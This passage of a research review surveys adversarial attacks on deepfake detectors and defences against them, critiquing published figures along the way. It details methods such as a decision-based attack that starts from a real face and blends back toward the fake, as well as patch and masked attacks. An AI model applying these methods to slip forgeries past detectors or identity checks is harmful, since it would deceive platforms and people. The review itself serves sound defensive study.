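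The gain probably does not come from erasing the abnormal fine patterns that reveal a fake. Jia and colleagues also restricted the frequency steps to coarse, medium or fine patterns. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 fooled XceptionNet on 49.1% of the fakes when restricted to coarse patterns, 48.0% with medium ones and 47.1% with fine ones. If the attack worked by erasing the abnormal fine patterns, restricting it to coarse ones should have weakened it considerably.

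The white-box results may exaggerate the hybrid attack's advantage. The ordinary pixel attack fooled XceptionNet on only 61.6% of the fakes, although it could change each pixel by about 25 levels. Hussain and colleagues fooled the same type of network on 99.85% of frames with changes of about one level. The two groups used separately trained detectors and different frames, but a gap this large suggests that the pixel attack in the 2022 comparison was poorly tuned.

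The paper also recommends computing a perturbation on several substitute models at once, but one of its main examples uses the wrong figure. It states that adding EfficientNet-b4 to ResNet-50 raised the success rate on XceptionNet from 8.5% to 38.2%. The 8.5% is the rate for perturbations computed on XceptionNet and tested on ResNet-50. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 alone had reached 49.6% on XceptionNet, so adding EfficientNet-b4 lowered the success rate.

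Detectors that examine frequencies were no safer against a white-box attacker. The hybrid attack fooled two of them, F3-Net on 82.5% of the FaceForensics++ fakes and LRL on 99.3%. The success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 again varied widely, at 7.1% on F3-Net and 57.5% on LRL.

### Starting a decision-based attack

An attacker who uses a commercial service may see only its verdict, real or fake. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Face Forgery Detection*, designed an attack for this situation. Five of the six authors had also worked on the 2022 deformable patch, but this attack changes the whole image and has no mask or outline.

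Like the Boundary Attack, this attack needs a starting image that already fools the model. Random noise is a convenient start against an ImageNet classifier, because the classifier will usually assign a noisy picture to one of its many wrong classes. A forgery detector has only one wrong class for a fake, "real", and detectors usually label a noisy face as fake because adding noise is a common form of manipulation. When Chen and colleagues tried random starts with three existing attacks, the success rate was close to 0%.

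Starting the attack from a photograph of a real face is more reliable, but traces of the photograph can remain in the finished image. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted the real face before the attack. They had no access to the detector's internals, so they guided the adjustment with FaceNet, a freely available face recognition model.

Write x for the fake, x_r for the real face and Z for the output of one of FaceNet's middle layers. The method looks for a small change δ that minimises

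cos(Z(x), Z(x_r + δ)), with |δ| ≤ 0.031 at every pixel.

On a scale of 0 to 255, this limit is about 8 brightness levels. The change makes the real face less similar to the fake in FaceNet's representation. If the detector represents faces similarly, the change should also move the real face further from the fake in the detector's representation, and so deeper into the region it classifies as real. The calculation takes ten gradient steps on FaceNet and no queries to the detector.

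### How similar the two kinds of model are

This reasoning depends on how similar face recognition models are to forgery detectors. Chen and colleagues averaged the middle-layer outputs of both kinds of model over 256 frames from FaceForensics++ and measured the cosine similarity between the averages. They describe the result as a high correlation and attribute it to the general facial features that both kinds of model learn.

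A high cosine similarity is weak evidence here. The middle layers of many networks output no negative numbers, and two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even if they are unrelated. Two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. There is also no reason why the tenth number in FaceNet's output should describe the same feature as the tenth number in a detector's. Chen and colleagues do not report a comparison with a network that was never trained on faces, which would have been a useful control.

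Chen and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing, on 128 faces, how many queries the attack needs with and without FaceNet. The table gives the average number of queries for a successful attack and shows the effect of frequency noise, the other new component.

| Version of the attack | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 57.79 | 167.99 |
| Frequency noise only | 53.95 | 164.23 |
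| FaceNet start only | 27.25 | 160.04 |
| Both | 23.75 | 158.42 |

Starting from the adjustment computed on FaceNet halved the number of queries on ResNet-50 but saved less than 5% on the vision transformer ViT. Chen and colleagues suggest that the saving was smaller because ViT's features are less closely related to FaceNet's. The ResNet-50 result shows that the adjustment helps, but not that it helps because FaceNet was trained on faces. An adjustment computed on an ordinary ImageNet classifier might have worked as well.

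### From a real face back to the fake

The attack next blends the fake with the adjusted real face, using binary search to find the smallest change that makes the detector label the result as real. Suppose the two pictures differ by at most 200 brightness levels at any pixel. The first test lets each pixel of the fake move up to 100 levels towards the real face. A pixel that differs by 80 levels takes the real face's value, while one that differs by 150 moves only 100. If the detector labels the result as real, the next test allows 50 levels; otherwise, it allows 150. Ten such tests locate the smallest limit that works to within about a fifth of a level.

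If this limit is still too high, the attacker tries to reduce it in a series of passes. Each pass applies the cosine transform to the whole image and adds random noise of a fixed strength to every frequency. It then converts the result back to pixels and clips the changes to a limit about one brightness level lower than before. The attacker queries the detector and keeps the new image if the label is still "real". Next, the attacker reverses the change at some randomly chosen pixels and queries the detector again. An attack succeeds once no pixel differs from the original fake by more than 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels.

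The attack adds noise to the image's frequencies because many detectors examine them. As the table shows, the noise saves few queries, but it has a clearer benefit for image quality. On XceptionNet, it reduced the mean squared error from 74.4 to 42.7, so a pixel typically changed by 6.5 levels instead of 8.6. The error was 127.4 for SignFlip, an earlier decision-based attack on which the new one builds.

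### Results on six detectors

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on six detectors, using 560 frames from FaceForensics++ and 500 from CelebDF, a dataset of celebrity deepfakes. Four of the detectors work only on pixels, while F3Net and M2TR also use frequencies. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries. The table compares the new attack with the older attack that needed the fewest queries on average, among those that fooled the detector on at least 90% of the faces.

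| Dataset | Detector | Success, new attack | Average queries | Median queries | Best older attack, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | ResNet-50 | 100% | 21.7 | 12 | SignFlip, 53.5 |
| FaceForensics++ | XceptionNet | 100% | 12.7 | 12 | SignFlip, 63.9 |
| FaceForensics++ | EfficientNet-b4 | 97.0% | 39.9 | 34 | HSJA, 246.3 |
| FaceForensics++ | ViT | 100% | 139.9 | 42 | SignFlip, 167.9 |
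| FaceForensics++ | F3Net | 100% | 152.3 | 114 | RayS, 140.3 |
| FaceForensics++ | M2TR | 100% | 79.2 | 60 | SignFlip, 102.1 |
| CelebDF | ResNet-50 | 100% | 33.0 | 12 | SignFlip, 33.4 |
| CelebDF | XceptionNet | 100% | 12.5 | 12 | SignFlip, 15.3 |
| CelebDF | EfficientNet-b4 | 100% | 15.5 | 12 | SignFlip, 20.3 |
| CelebDF | ViT | 100% | 283.3 | 92 | RayS, 237.8 |
| CelebDF | F3Net | 100% | 12.6 | 12 | SignFlip, 19.5 |
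| CelebDF | M2TR | 100% | 32.7 | 12 | RayS, 84.2 |

The new attack needed fewer queries than the best older attack in ten of the twelve tests. The exceptions were F3Net on FaceForensics++ and ViT on CelebDF, where RayS needed fewer. Analyzing image frequencies did not consistently protect detectors. F3Net, which uses frequency information, required the most queries of any detector on FaceForensics++ but was among the easiest to fool on CelebDF.

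In seven of the tests, the median was 12 queries, ten for the binary search and two for a single pass. Since one pass lowers the limit by only about one brightness level, the binary search alone must have brought the change down to about 14 levels or less, close to the target of 13, on at least half of the faces in these tests. SignFlip also had a median of 12 on five of the six CelebDF detectors. For many faces, a faint blend with a real photograph was almost enough to fool the detector.

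This also explains how an attacker who sees only labels could need far fewer queries than the score-based attacker of Hussain and colleagues, who used 985 per frame with changes of similar size. The score-based attack started from the fake and used 20 queries per step to estimate the gradient. The decision-based attack started from a point the detector already classified as real, and only had to find how far it could move back toward the fake without losing that label.

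The query counts cover only successful attacks, which can make an attack look more efficient than it is. On EfficientNet-b4, the new attack failed on 17 of the 560 FaceForensics++ faces. If each failure used all 10,000 queries, the average over all faces would be about 342 queries instead of 40. The same calculation gives an average of about 612 for HSJA, which would then need less than twice as many queries as the new attack, instead of about six times as many.

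Some of the older attacks failed completely on certain detectors. SignFlip and RayS fooled EfficientNet-b4 on none of the 560 FaceForensics++ faces, while HSJA succeeded on 96.25%. The complete lack of successes suggests that SignFlip and RayS could not make progress from their starting images, so their failure is not evidence that EfficientNet-b4 is robust.

JPEG compression offered little protection when the attacker's queries passed through it. On ResNet-50, the average number of queries rose from 21.7 to 36.9, and every attack still succeeded. Chen and colleagues also computed altered faces on detectors trained on CelebDF and tested them on the same types of network trained on FaceForensics++. ResNet-50 labelled 59.6% of these fakes as real, compared with 8.8% of the unaltered ones. The rates for ViT were 81.0% and 17.8%.

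Chen and colleagues emphasise that the altered fakes can also pass face recognition, which matters for identity checks that use both a forgery detector and a recognition model. A recognition model accepted 73.39% of them as the right person, but it also accepted 73.75% of the unaltered fakes, 72.67% of those altered by SignFlip and 71.96% of those altered by RayS. These rates differ by at most ten of the 560 faces, so the result reflects the quality of the original forgeries more than any advantage of the new attack.

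In a test on 100 frames, a commercial detection service judged 66% of the altered fakes to be real when the limit was about 16 levels, compared with 40% for SignFlip. At about 32 levels, the rates were 75% and 74%. The difference at the tighter limit is too large to be plausibly due to chance. However, the results do not include the share of unaltered fakes that the service judged real, so it is unclear how much the attack raised the rate.

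Some attackers would not need to alter an image. Carlini and Farid point out that someone who wants a photograph for an invented person can try another synthetic face if the first one fails. If a detector catches 90% of such faces, the attacker will need ten uploads on average to get one through, slightly fewer than the 12 queries of a typical decision-based attack. The perturbation matters when the attacker needs one particular fake to pass, such as a video of a politician.

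### Hardening the detectors

Early defences did poorly against strong attacks. Gandhi and Jain trained detectors with a penalty on large gradients, so that small changes to the image would affect the output less. These detectors caught an average of 0.5% of the fakes altered with the strongest white-box attack tested. A second defence rebuilt each image with a generative network to remove the perturbation. It detected 95% of altered fakes that had fooled the original detector, but the test included only 100 images, and the attacker had not adapted to the rebuilding step. Local gradient smoothing also looked effective against patches until Chiang and colleagues adapted their attack to it.

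Adversarial training has produced better results. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning*, trained detectors on altered videos as well as ordinary ones. They minimised a loss with three parts:

L = L_class + (1 − cos(f(x), f(x_adv))) + 0.1 · cos(f(x_real), f(x_fake)).

Here f(x) is the vector that the detector computes for a video x. The first part penalises wrong labels. The second keeps the vector of an altered video x_adv close to that of the original, so that the perturbation has less effect. The third pushes the vectors of real and fake videos apart, which is meant to preserve accuracy on unaltered videos.

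For the main experiments, Khan and colleagues trained RealForensics, a detector that examines short video clips, on three of the four forgery methods in FaceForensics++ and tested it on the fourth. They then averaged the results over all four choices of test method. The table gives the detector's AUC in per cent. The white-box attack took ten gradient steps and could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. TRADES is an earlier form of adversarial training that also tries to limit the loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs.

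| Training | No attack | White-box attack | Universal perturbation | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 36.8 |
| Adversarial | 78.4 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 80.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 76.7 | 69.3 | 82.4 |
| Feature similarity | 89.8 | 80.7 | 74.7 | 87.5 |

With feature similarity learning, the detector scored only 1.7 points lower on unaltered videos and almost 80 points higher under the white-box attack. Most of that gain comes from the second part of the loss function. In a test on another dataset, DeeperForensics, the AUC under attack was 1.0% with the first part alone, 81.3% with the first two and 83.6% with all three.

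A detector with an AUC of about 80% still misses many fakes. If the scores of real and fake videos followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real videos would catch about 56% of the unaltered fakes and only 34% of the altered ones. These estimates are rough because the actual distributions may differ, but an AUC of about 80% may not be enough for a platform that must avoid accusing genuine users.

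Khan and colleagues also hardened two detectors that examine single frames, reporting accuracy instead of AUC. Under the white-box attack, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 81.7% on XceptionNet and from 6.2% to 79.5% on MesoNet, a smaller network. TRADES reached 80.8% and 78.2%, and did slightly better than the new method on MesoNet under two other attacks. The comparison doesn't include accuracy on unaltered frames, so it is unknown how much hardening lowers it for these two detectors.

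The tests do not show whether the hardened detectors would resist the decision-based attack of 2023. The white-box attack in the tests resembled the one used in training, with ten steps instead of five, whereas the decision-based attack starts from a real face and may change each pixel by 13 levels instead of 8. A hardened detector might resist it, since adversarial training often helps against attacks not used in training, but it might also fail, because resistance usually weakens as the permitted change grows. Running the 2023 attack on one of the hardened detectors would answer the question with fairly little effort.

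### Old fakes and uneven transfer

Most of these experiments used fakes that are now dated. Ma and colleagues divide forgery datasets into three generations and place FaceForensics++ in the first, which contains many fakes that people can easily spot. The second includes CelebDF, DeeperForensics and the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset, which Jia and colleagues also used. The third includes WildDeepfake, a collection of internet videos whose forgery methods are unknown, and ForgeryNet, with 2.9 million images. None of the attacks described above used a third-generation dataset. Detectors may catch fewer of these newer fakes even without an attack, and the clues they rely on may be easier or harder to disturb.

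In September 2026, researchers were still trying to explain why adversarial examples transfer between detectors. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) treats transfer as an established practical threat, but criticises earlier analyses for testing only a few complete detection systems or grouping results by broad differences between models and datasets. The paper comes with code and benchmark resources for more detailed comparisons.

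In experiments by Jia and colleagues, perturbations computed on ResNet-50 fooled XceptionNet about half the time, while those computed on EfficientNet-b4 almost never did. Both source models differ in architecture from XceptionNet, so an analysis that recorded only "different architecture, same dataset" would group the two results together and miss the difference between them.

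## What patch results say about forgery detectors

Perturbations transfer well between some forgery detectors and hardly at all between others, so a weakness in an image classifier or face recognition model may not exist in a forgery detector. No published study appears to have optimised the outline of a patch against a forgery detector, and the only test of a visible patch seems to be Carlini and Farid's, which used a square.

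### A square patch on a detector

Carlini and Farid had white-box access to a ResNet-50 forgery detector that other researchers had built. They used 5,000 images to optimise the texture of a square patch so that the same pattern would make any fake pass as real. The patch measured 24×24 pixels, or 1.1% of the image. On 10,000 other fakes, it lowered the detector's AUC from 0.966 to 0.085.

With an AUC of 0.085, the detector can catch at most about 9% of patched fakes at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real pictures. If it catches a share T of the fakes at that threshold, it catches at least that share at every looser one. The AUC must then be at least 0.95 × T, so T is at most 0.085/0.95.

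A patch with an ordinary outline can thus defeat a forgery detector. In the published examples, the patch is in the upper left corner, so it does not need to cover the traces of forgery. But this detector classifies whole images of any subject. A face forgery detector usually crops the image to the face first, which could remove a patch in the corner.

The experiment does not test the effect of shape, because Carlini and Farid tried only a square patch. They also did not report results for a plain or random square. If a square of this size already gets most fakes past the detector, optimising the outline could make a large difference only with smaller patches.

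### Faint changes confined to parts of the image

Other attacks limit where the image may change but keep the changes faint. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples for Fake Image Detection* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the Key Region Attack, which uses the detector's gradients to choose the region. For each of several layers of the network, the algorithm makes a heatmap, scaled from 0 to 1, of how strongly each part of the image affects the output. A pixel belongs to the region only if its value exceeds a threshold in every heatmap. The threshold starts at 0.8 and falls in steps of 0.1 until the attack succeeds, so a pixel with the values 0.90, 0.85 and 0.65 would join when the threshold reaches 0.6.

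With white-box access, Liao and colleagues' attack reduced the accuracy of three detectors on FaceForensics++ from 99% to less than 1% while changing about 1% of the pixels. It made the detectors classify fakes as real and real faces as fake. On a synthetic-image detector, the attack changed only 0.1% of the pixels, which Liao and colleagues contrast with the 11% that Carlini and Farid needed. However, Carlini and Farid's attack could change each pixel by only one brightness level, and Liao and colleagues do not state their limit.

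The transfer results are harder to interpret. When Liao and colleagues tried the altered images on other detectors, accuracy fell to between 36% and 59%, averaging 48% over nine tests. They describe this as good transfer. But if half the test images were real, a detector that labelled every altered image as fake would score 50% without letting any fake pass as real. Only accuracy below 50% would show that some fakes passed. An accuracy of 36%, for example, would require at least 28% of the fakes to pass.

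In *Imperceptible Face Forgery Attack via Adversarial Semantic Mask*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2024) used facial anatomy to choose which regions to perturb. A network divides the face into parts such as the eyes, nose, lips and hair. Each part's score is its average value on a class activation map, which shows how strongly each area of the image supports the detector's label. Liu and colleagues chose the eyes, eyebrows and nose. Their algorithm computes a perturbation for the whole face, then removes it outside those parts.

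The table compares the attack's success rates (%) on 1,000 fakes from the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset with those of PGD, a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps on every pixel. The last two columns are averages over the three networks not used to compute the perturbation.

| Computed on | PGD, same network | Masked, same network | PGD, other networks | Masked, other networks |
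|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | 85.2 | 85.3 | 13.5 | 22.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 15.4 | 28.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 26.9 | 43.1 | 29.1 | 51.7 |
| EfficientNet-b4 | 48.4 | 65.9 | 16.4 | 28.5 |

An attacker who may change every pixel could choose to change only the eyes, eyebrows and nose, so the best whole-face attack must be at least as strong as the best masked one. The mask therefore cannot explain the masked attack's higher white-box rates. The two attacks also maximise different losses. PGD targets the detector's label, while the masked attack pushes the detector's internal features away from their original values, which may also be why it transfers better.

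Liu and colleagues ran their attack with and without its mask, but reported only image quality for the unmasked version, so it is unknown how much confining the noise to the mask lowers the success rate. The quality figures are also doubtful. The mask reduced the mean squared error from 63.7 to 0.076, a factor of about 840. If the noise was equally strong everywhere, the mask covered only about 120 of the picture's 102,400 pixels, too few to cover two eyes, two eyebrows and a nose.

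In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024), Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues provide better evidence that the choice of region matters. They divided each fake into superpixels, small groups of similar neighbouring pixels, and ran the same score-based attack on the one, two or three superpixels that an explanation method ranked highest. Two of the five explanation methods, LIME and RISE, cover random parts of the image and record how the output changes. The table shows the detector's accuracy (%) on FaceForensics++ fakes.

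| Forgery method | No attack | One region, LIME | One region, RISE | Three regions, LIME | Three regions, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 97.8 | 73.5 | 87.7 | 24.5 | 68.6 |
| Face2Face | 97.7 | 80.3 | 84.3 | 48.4 | 62.2 |
| FaceSwap | 98.2 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 55.9 | 73.4 |
| NeuralTextures | 92.4 | 57.9 | 78.3 | 19.7 | 51.3 |

On DeepFakes, choosing three regions with LIME lowered accuracy by 44 points more than choosing them with RISE. Position therefore matters for forgery detectors, as it does for face recognition. However, superpixels can differ in size, and a random choice of regions would have been a useful control.

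None of these three attacks optimises the outline of the region it changes. The borders come from facial anatomy, similar neighbouring pixels or a threshold on a heatmap. The Key Region Attack comes closest because its region adapts to the detector, but that region may consist of scattered pixels, and the changes inside it are faint.

### Whether an outline would carry over

If face recognition models and forgery detectors learn similar facial features, an attack on one should also disturb the other. Chen and colleagues reported that the features are similar. Their FaceNet-based starting image saved many queries when attacking a ResNet-50 detector but few when attacking ViT.

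FaceNet's middle layers gave better starting images than its first or last layers, even though the last layers are the most specialised in telling people apart. This suggests that whatever the models share is not specific to identity. FaceNet also worked better than the recognition models CosFace and ArcFace.

When two models share similar features, there is reason to expect that some perturbations will transfer between them, but less reason to expect that a patch's outline will. A whole-image perturbation can adjust every pixel to suit the shared features, while a plain patch with 36 rays has only 36 adjustable lengths. In the white-patch tests on image classifiers, filling the gaps between the spikes removed most of the effect, so success depended on fine details of the edge, and another network may not respond to those details.

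Guesmi and colleagues found that deformable patches can be less effective against quantised versions of the same network. A forgery detector differs more from a face recognition model, because it is trained on different data for a different task and often has a different architecture.

### Visible edits as signs of forgery

A patch might also work against the attacker, because a detector trained to find manipulation could treat any visible edit as evidence of it. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) explains detections by editing fakes until they pass as real. It does not edit real images until they are classed as fake, on the assumption that any artefact will make a real image look fake. The paper did not measure this.

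Some experimental evidence supports this. Tsigos and colleagues describe earlier work by Gowrisankar and colleagues, who found that blanking, blurring or randomly replacing parts of a face can make deepfake detection more accurate. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025) also describes covering parts of the image as a poor way to explain these detectors and uses adversarial changes instead. Random noise usually fails as a starting point for decision-based attacks for the same reason.

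The square patch was conspicuous, yet it made the detector classify fakes as real. Carlini and Farid also found it harder to make real images pass as fake than to make fakes pass as real. Using changes of one brightness level, they had to alter just under 7% of the pixels to get half of the real images misclassified, compared with 1% for half of the fakes. Those changes were invisible, so they don't show how the detector would classify a real face with a plain patch on it.

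*Deepfake Detection for Facial Images with Facemasks* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested a visible edit by adding unoptimised pictures of face masks to both real and fake faces. On DeepFakes images, XceptionNet's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 68.9% and its AUC from 0.975 to 0.803. If the masks had raised every face's fake score by the same amount, the ranking of the images, and therefore the AUC, would have stayed the same, so the masks must have hidden or disturbed some of the evidence.

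Ko and colleagues do not report separate error rates for real and fake faces, but covering part of a face probably made the MesoInception detector miss fakes rather than flag everything. Its accuracy on NeuralTextures images was 62.57% without masks and 49.97% with them. The test set contained 9,781 real faces and 9,792 fakes, so labelling every face as real would also give an accuracy of 49.97%.

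Covering the lower face still left some signs of forgery. When Ko and colleagues trained XceptionNet only on the part of the face above the mask, its accuracy on DeepFakes was 89.8%, almost as high as the original detector's on uncovered faces. The gap was larger on Face2Face, where accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 86.7% for the original detector. A defender may therefore be able to recover much of the accuracy lost to a plain patch by examining the rest of the face.

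Detectors can also miss small edits. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) found that detectors of AI-generated images performed worse when a generator had replaced less than 20% of the picture. But those edits were meant to blend in, unlike an adversarial patch.

A visible patch might even make a fake look more real to some detectors. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked detectors that pass an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then rebuilds it. These detectors take a close match between the image and its reconstruction as a sign that the image is fake. Faint changes across the whole image increased the difference between the two, so fakes passed as real, and the attack transferred between detectors of this kind. A noisy patch that the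 autoencoder rebuilds badly should have the same effect, but Demchenko and colleagues did not test patches.

### Finding and recognising the patched face

A patch can also prevent the forgery detector from judging the face. One of the older attacks that Chen and colleagues tested started by turning the image black, and a commercial service refused to process the image because it could not find a face. A refusal does not help an attacker whose fake must pass an identity check.

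This is probably a smaller problem for a small patch. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) describes patches that stop software from locating a face, but their texture was optimised for that purpose. A patch of random noise or a small picture of a face had no effect. A patch optimised against a forgery detector might accidentally interfere with face detection, so an experiment should record how often this happens.

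The requirement to match a particular person is a more serious constraint. Chen and colleagues also checked whether a commercial recognition service still accepted the altered fakes. When the limit on pixel changes rose from about 16 to about 32 brightness levels, the share of fakes that passed as real grew from 66% to 75%, but the reported recognition rate fell from 38% to 27%.

According to the paper, the recognition rates include only fakes that passed detection. That would mean 25 fakes got past both services at the lower limit on pixel changes and 20 at the higher one. But the rate for a rival attack would then be 21% of 40 successes, which is not a whole number of images. If the rates instead refer to all 100 frames, 38 and 27 fakes got past both. On either reading, stronger changes got more fakes past the detector but fewer past both services. A patch can change its pixels by any amount,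 so it could face the same trade-off, especially near the eyes or nose.

This objection applies only where identity matters. A picture of an invented person does not have to match anyone, and a misleading video only has to convince its viewers, though a visible patch might make them suspicious.

### An experiment on shape

The missing experiment would compare a circle, an optimised outline and that outline's convex hull on the same forgery detectors. Shrinking the hull to the outline's area would separate the effect of shape from that of size. Testing the full-sized hull too, as in the white-patch tests, would show whether covering the evidence is enough to fool the detectors. Area limits of 0.25%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the face crop would include sizes at which a circle does not already succeed almost every time.

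Each shape needs its own position search, with the same number of queries for every shape. Reusing one shape's position for the others would repeat the flaw in the infrared ink experiment. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* describes a study by Ryu and colleagues that tried random positions, the most influential positions and areas where adversarial noise was concentrated.

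Each shape would appear once in a plain colour and once with an optimised texture, with the same loss and number of steps throughout. The main test would use 2,000 fakes that the detector caught before the patches were added. With success rates near 50%, the difference between two shapes would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, small enough to detect a 5-point gain. Putting the same plain patches on real faces would show whether the detector treats visible edits as signs of forgery.

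To test carry-over directly, the researchers would also compute plain outlines on a face recognition model and paste them onto the fakes without further changes. Outlines computed on an ImageNet classifier would serve as a control. The possible results have different implications:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Plain optimised outlines fool detectors more often than circles and hulls of equal area | Forgery detectors have a weakness to shape itself |
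| Outlines from the recognition model keep this advantage, but those from the ImageNet classifier lose it | The weakness carries over through facial features |
| Both kinds of outline keep the advantage | The weakness carries over, but not because both models process faces |
| All textured shapes succeed equally often, and all plain shapes fail | Detectors are vulnerable to patches, but the outline adds nothing |
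| Plain patches of every shape make real faces look fake and leave fakes detected | Visible edits count as signs of forgery |

Even a successful transfer would not show that a network's weakness to shaped patches predicts a weak forgery detector. To show that, researchers would have to train several architectures for both face recognition and forgery detection, then compare each architecture's position in the two vulnerability rankings. A convincing test would need more than four architectures, because with four the rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.
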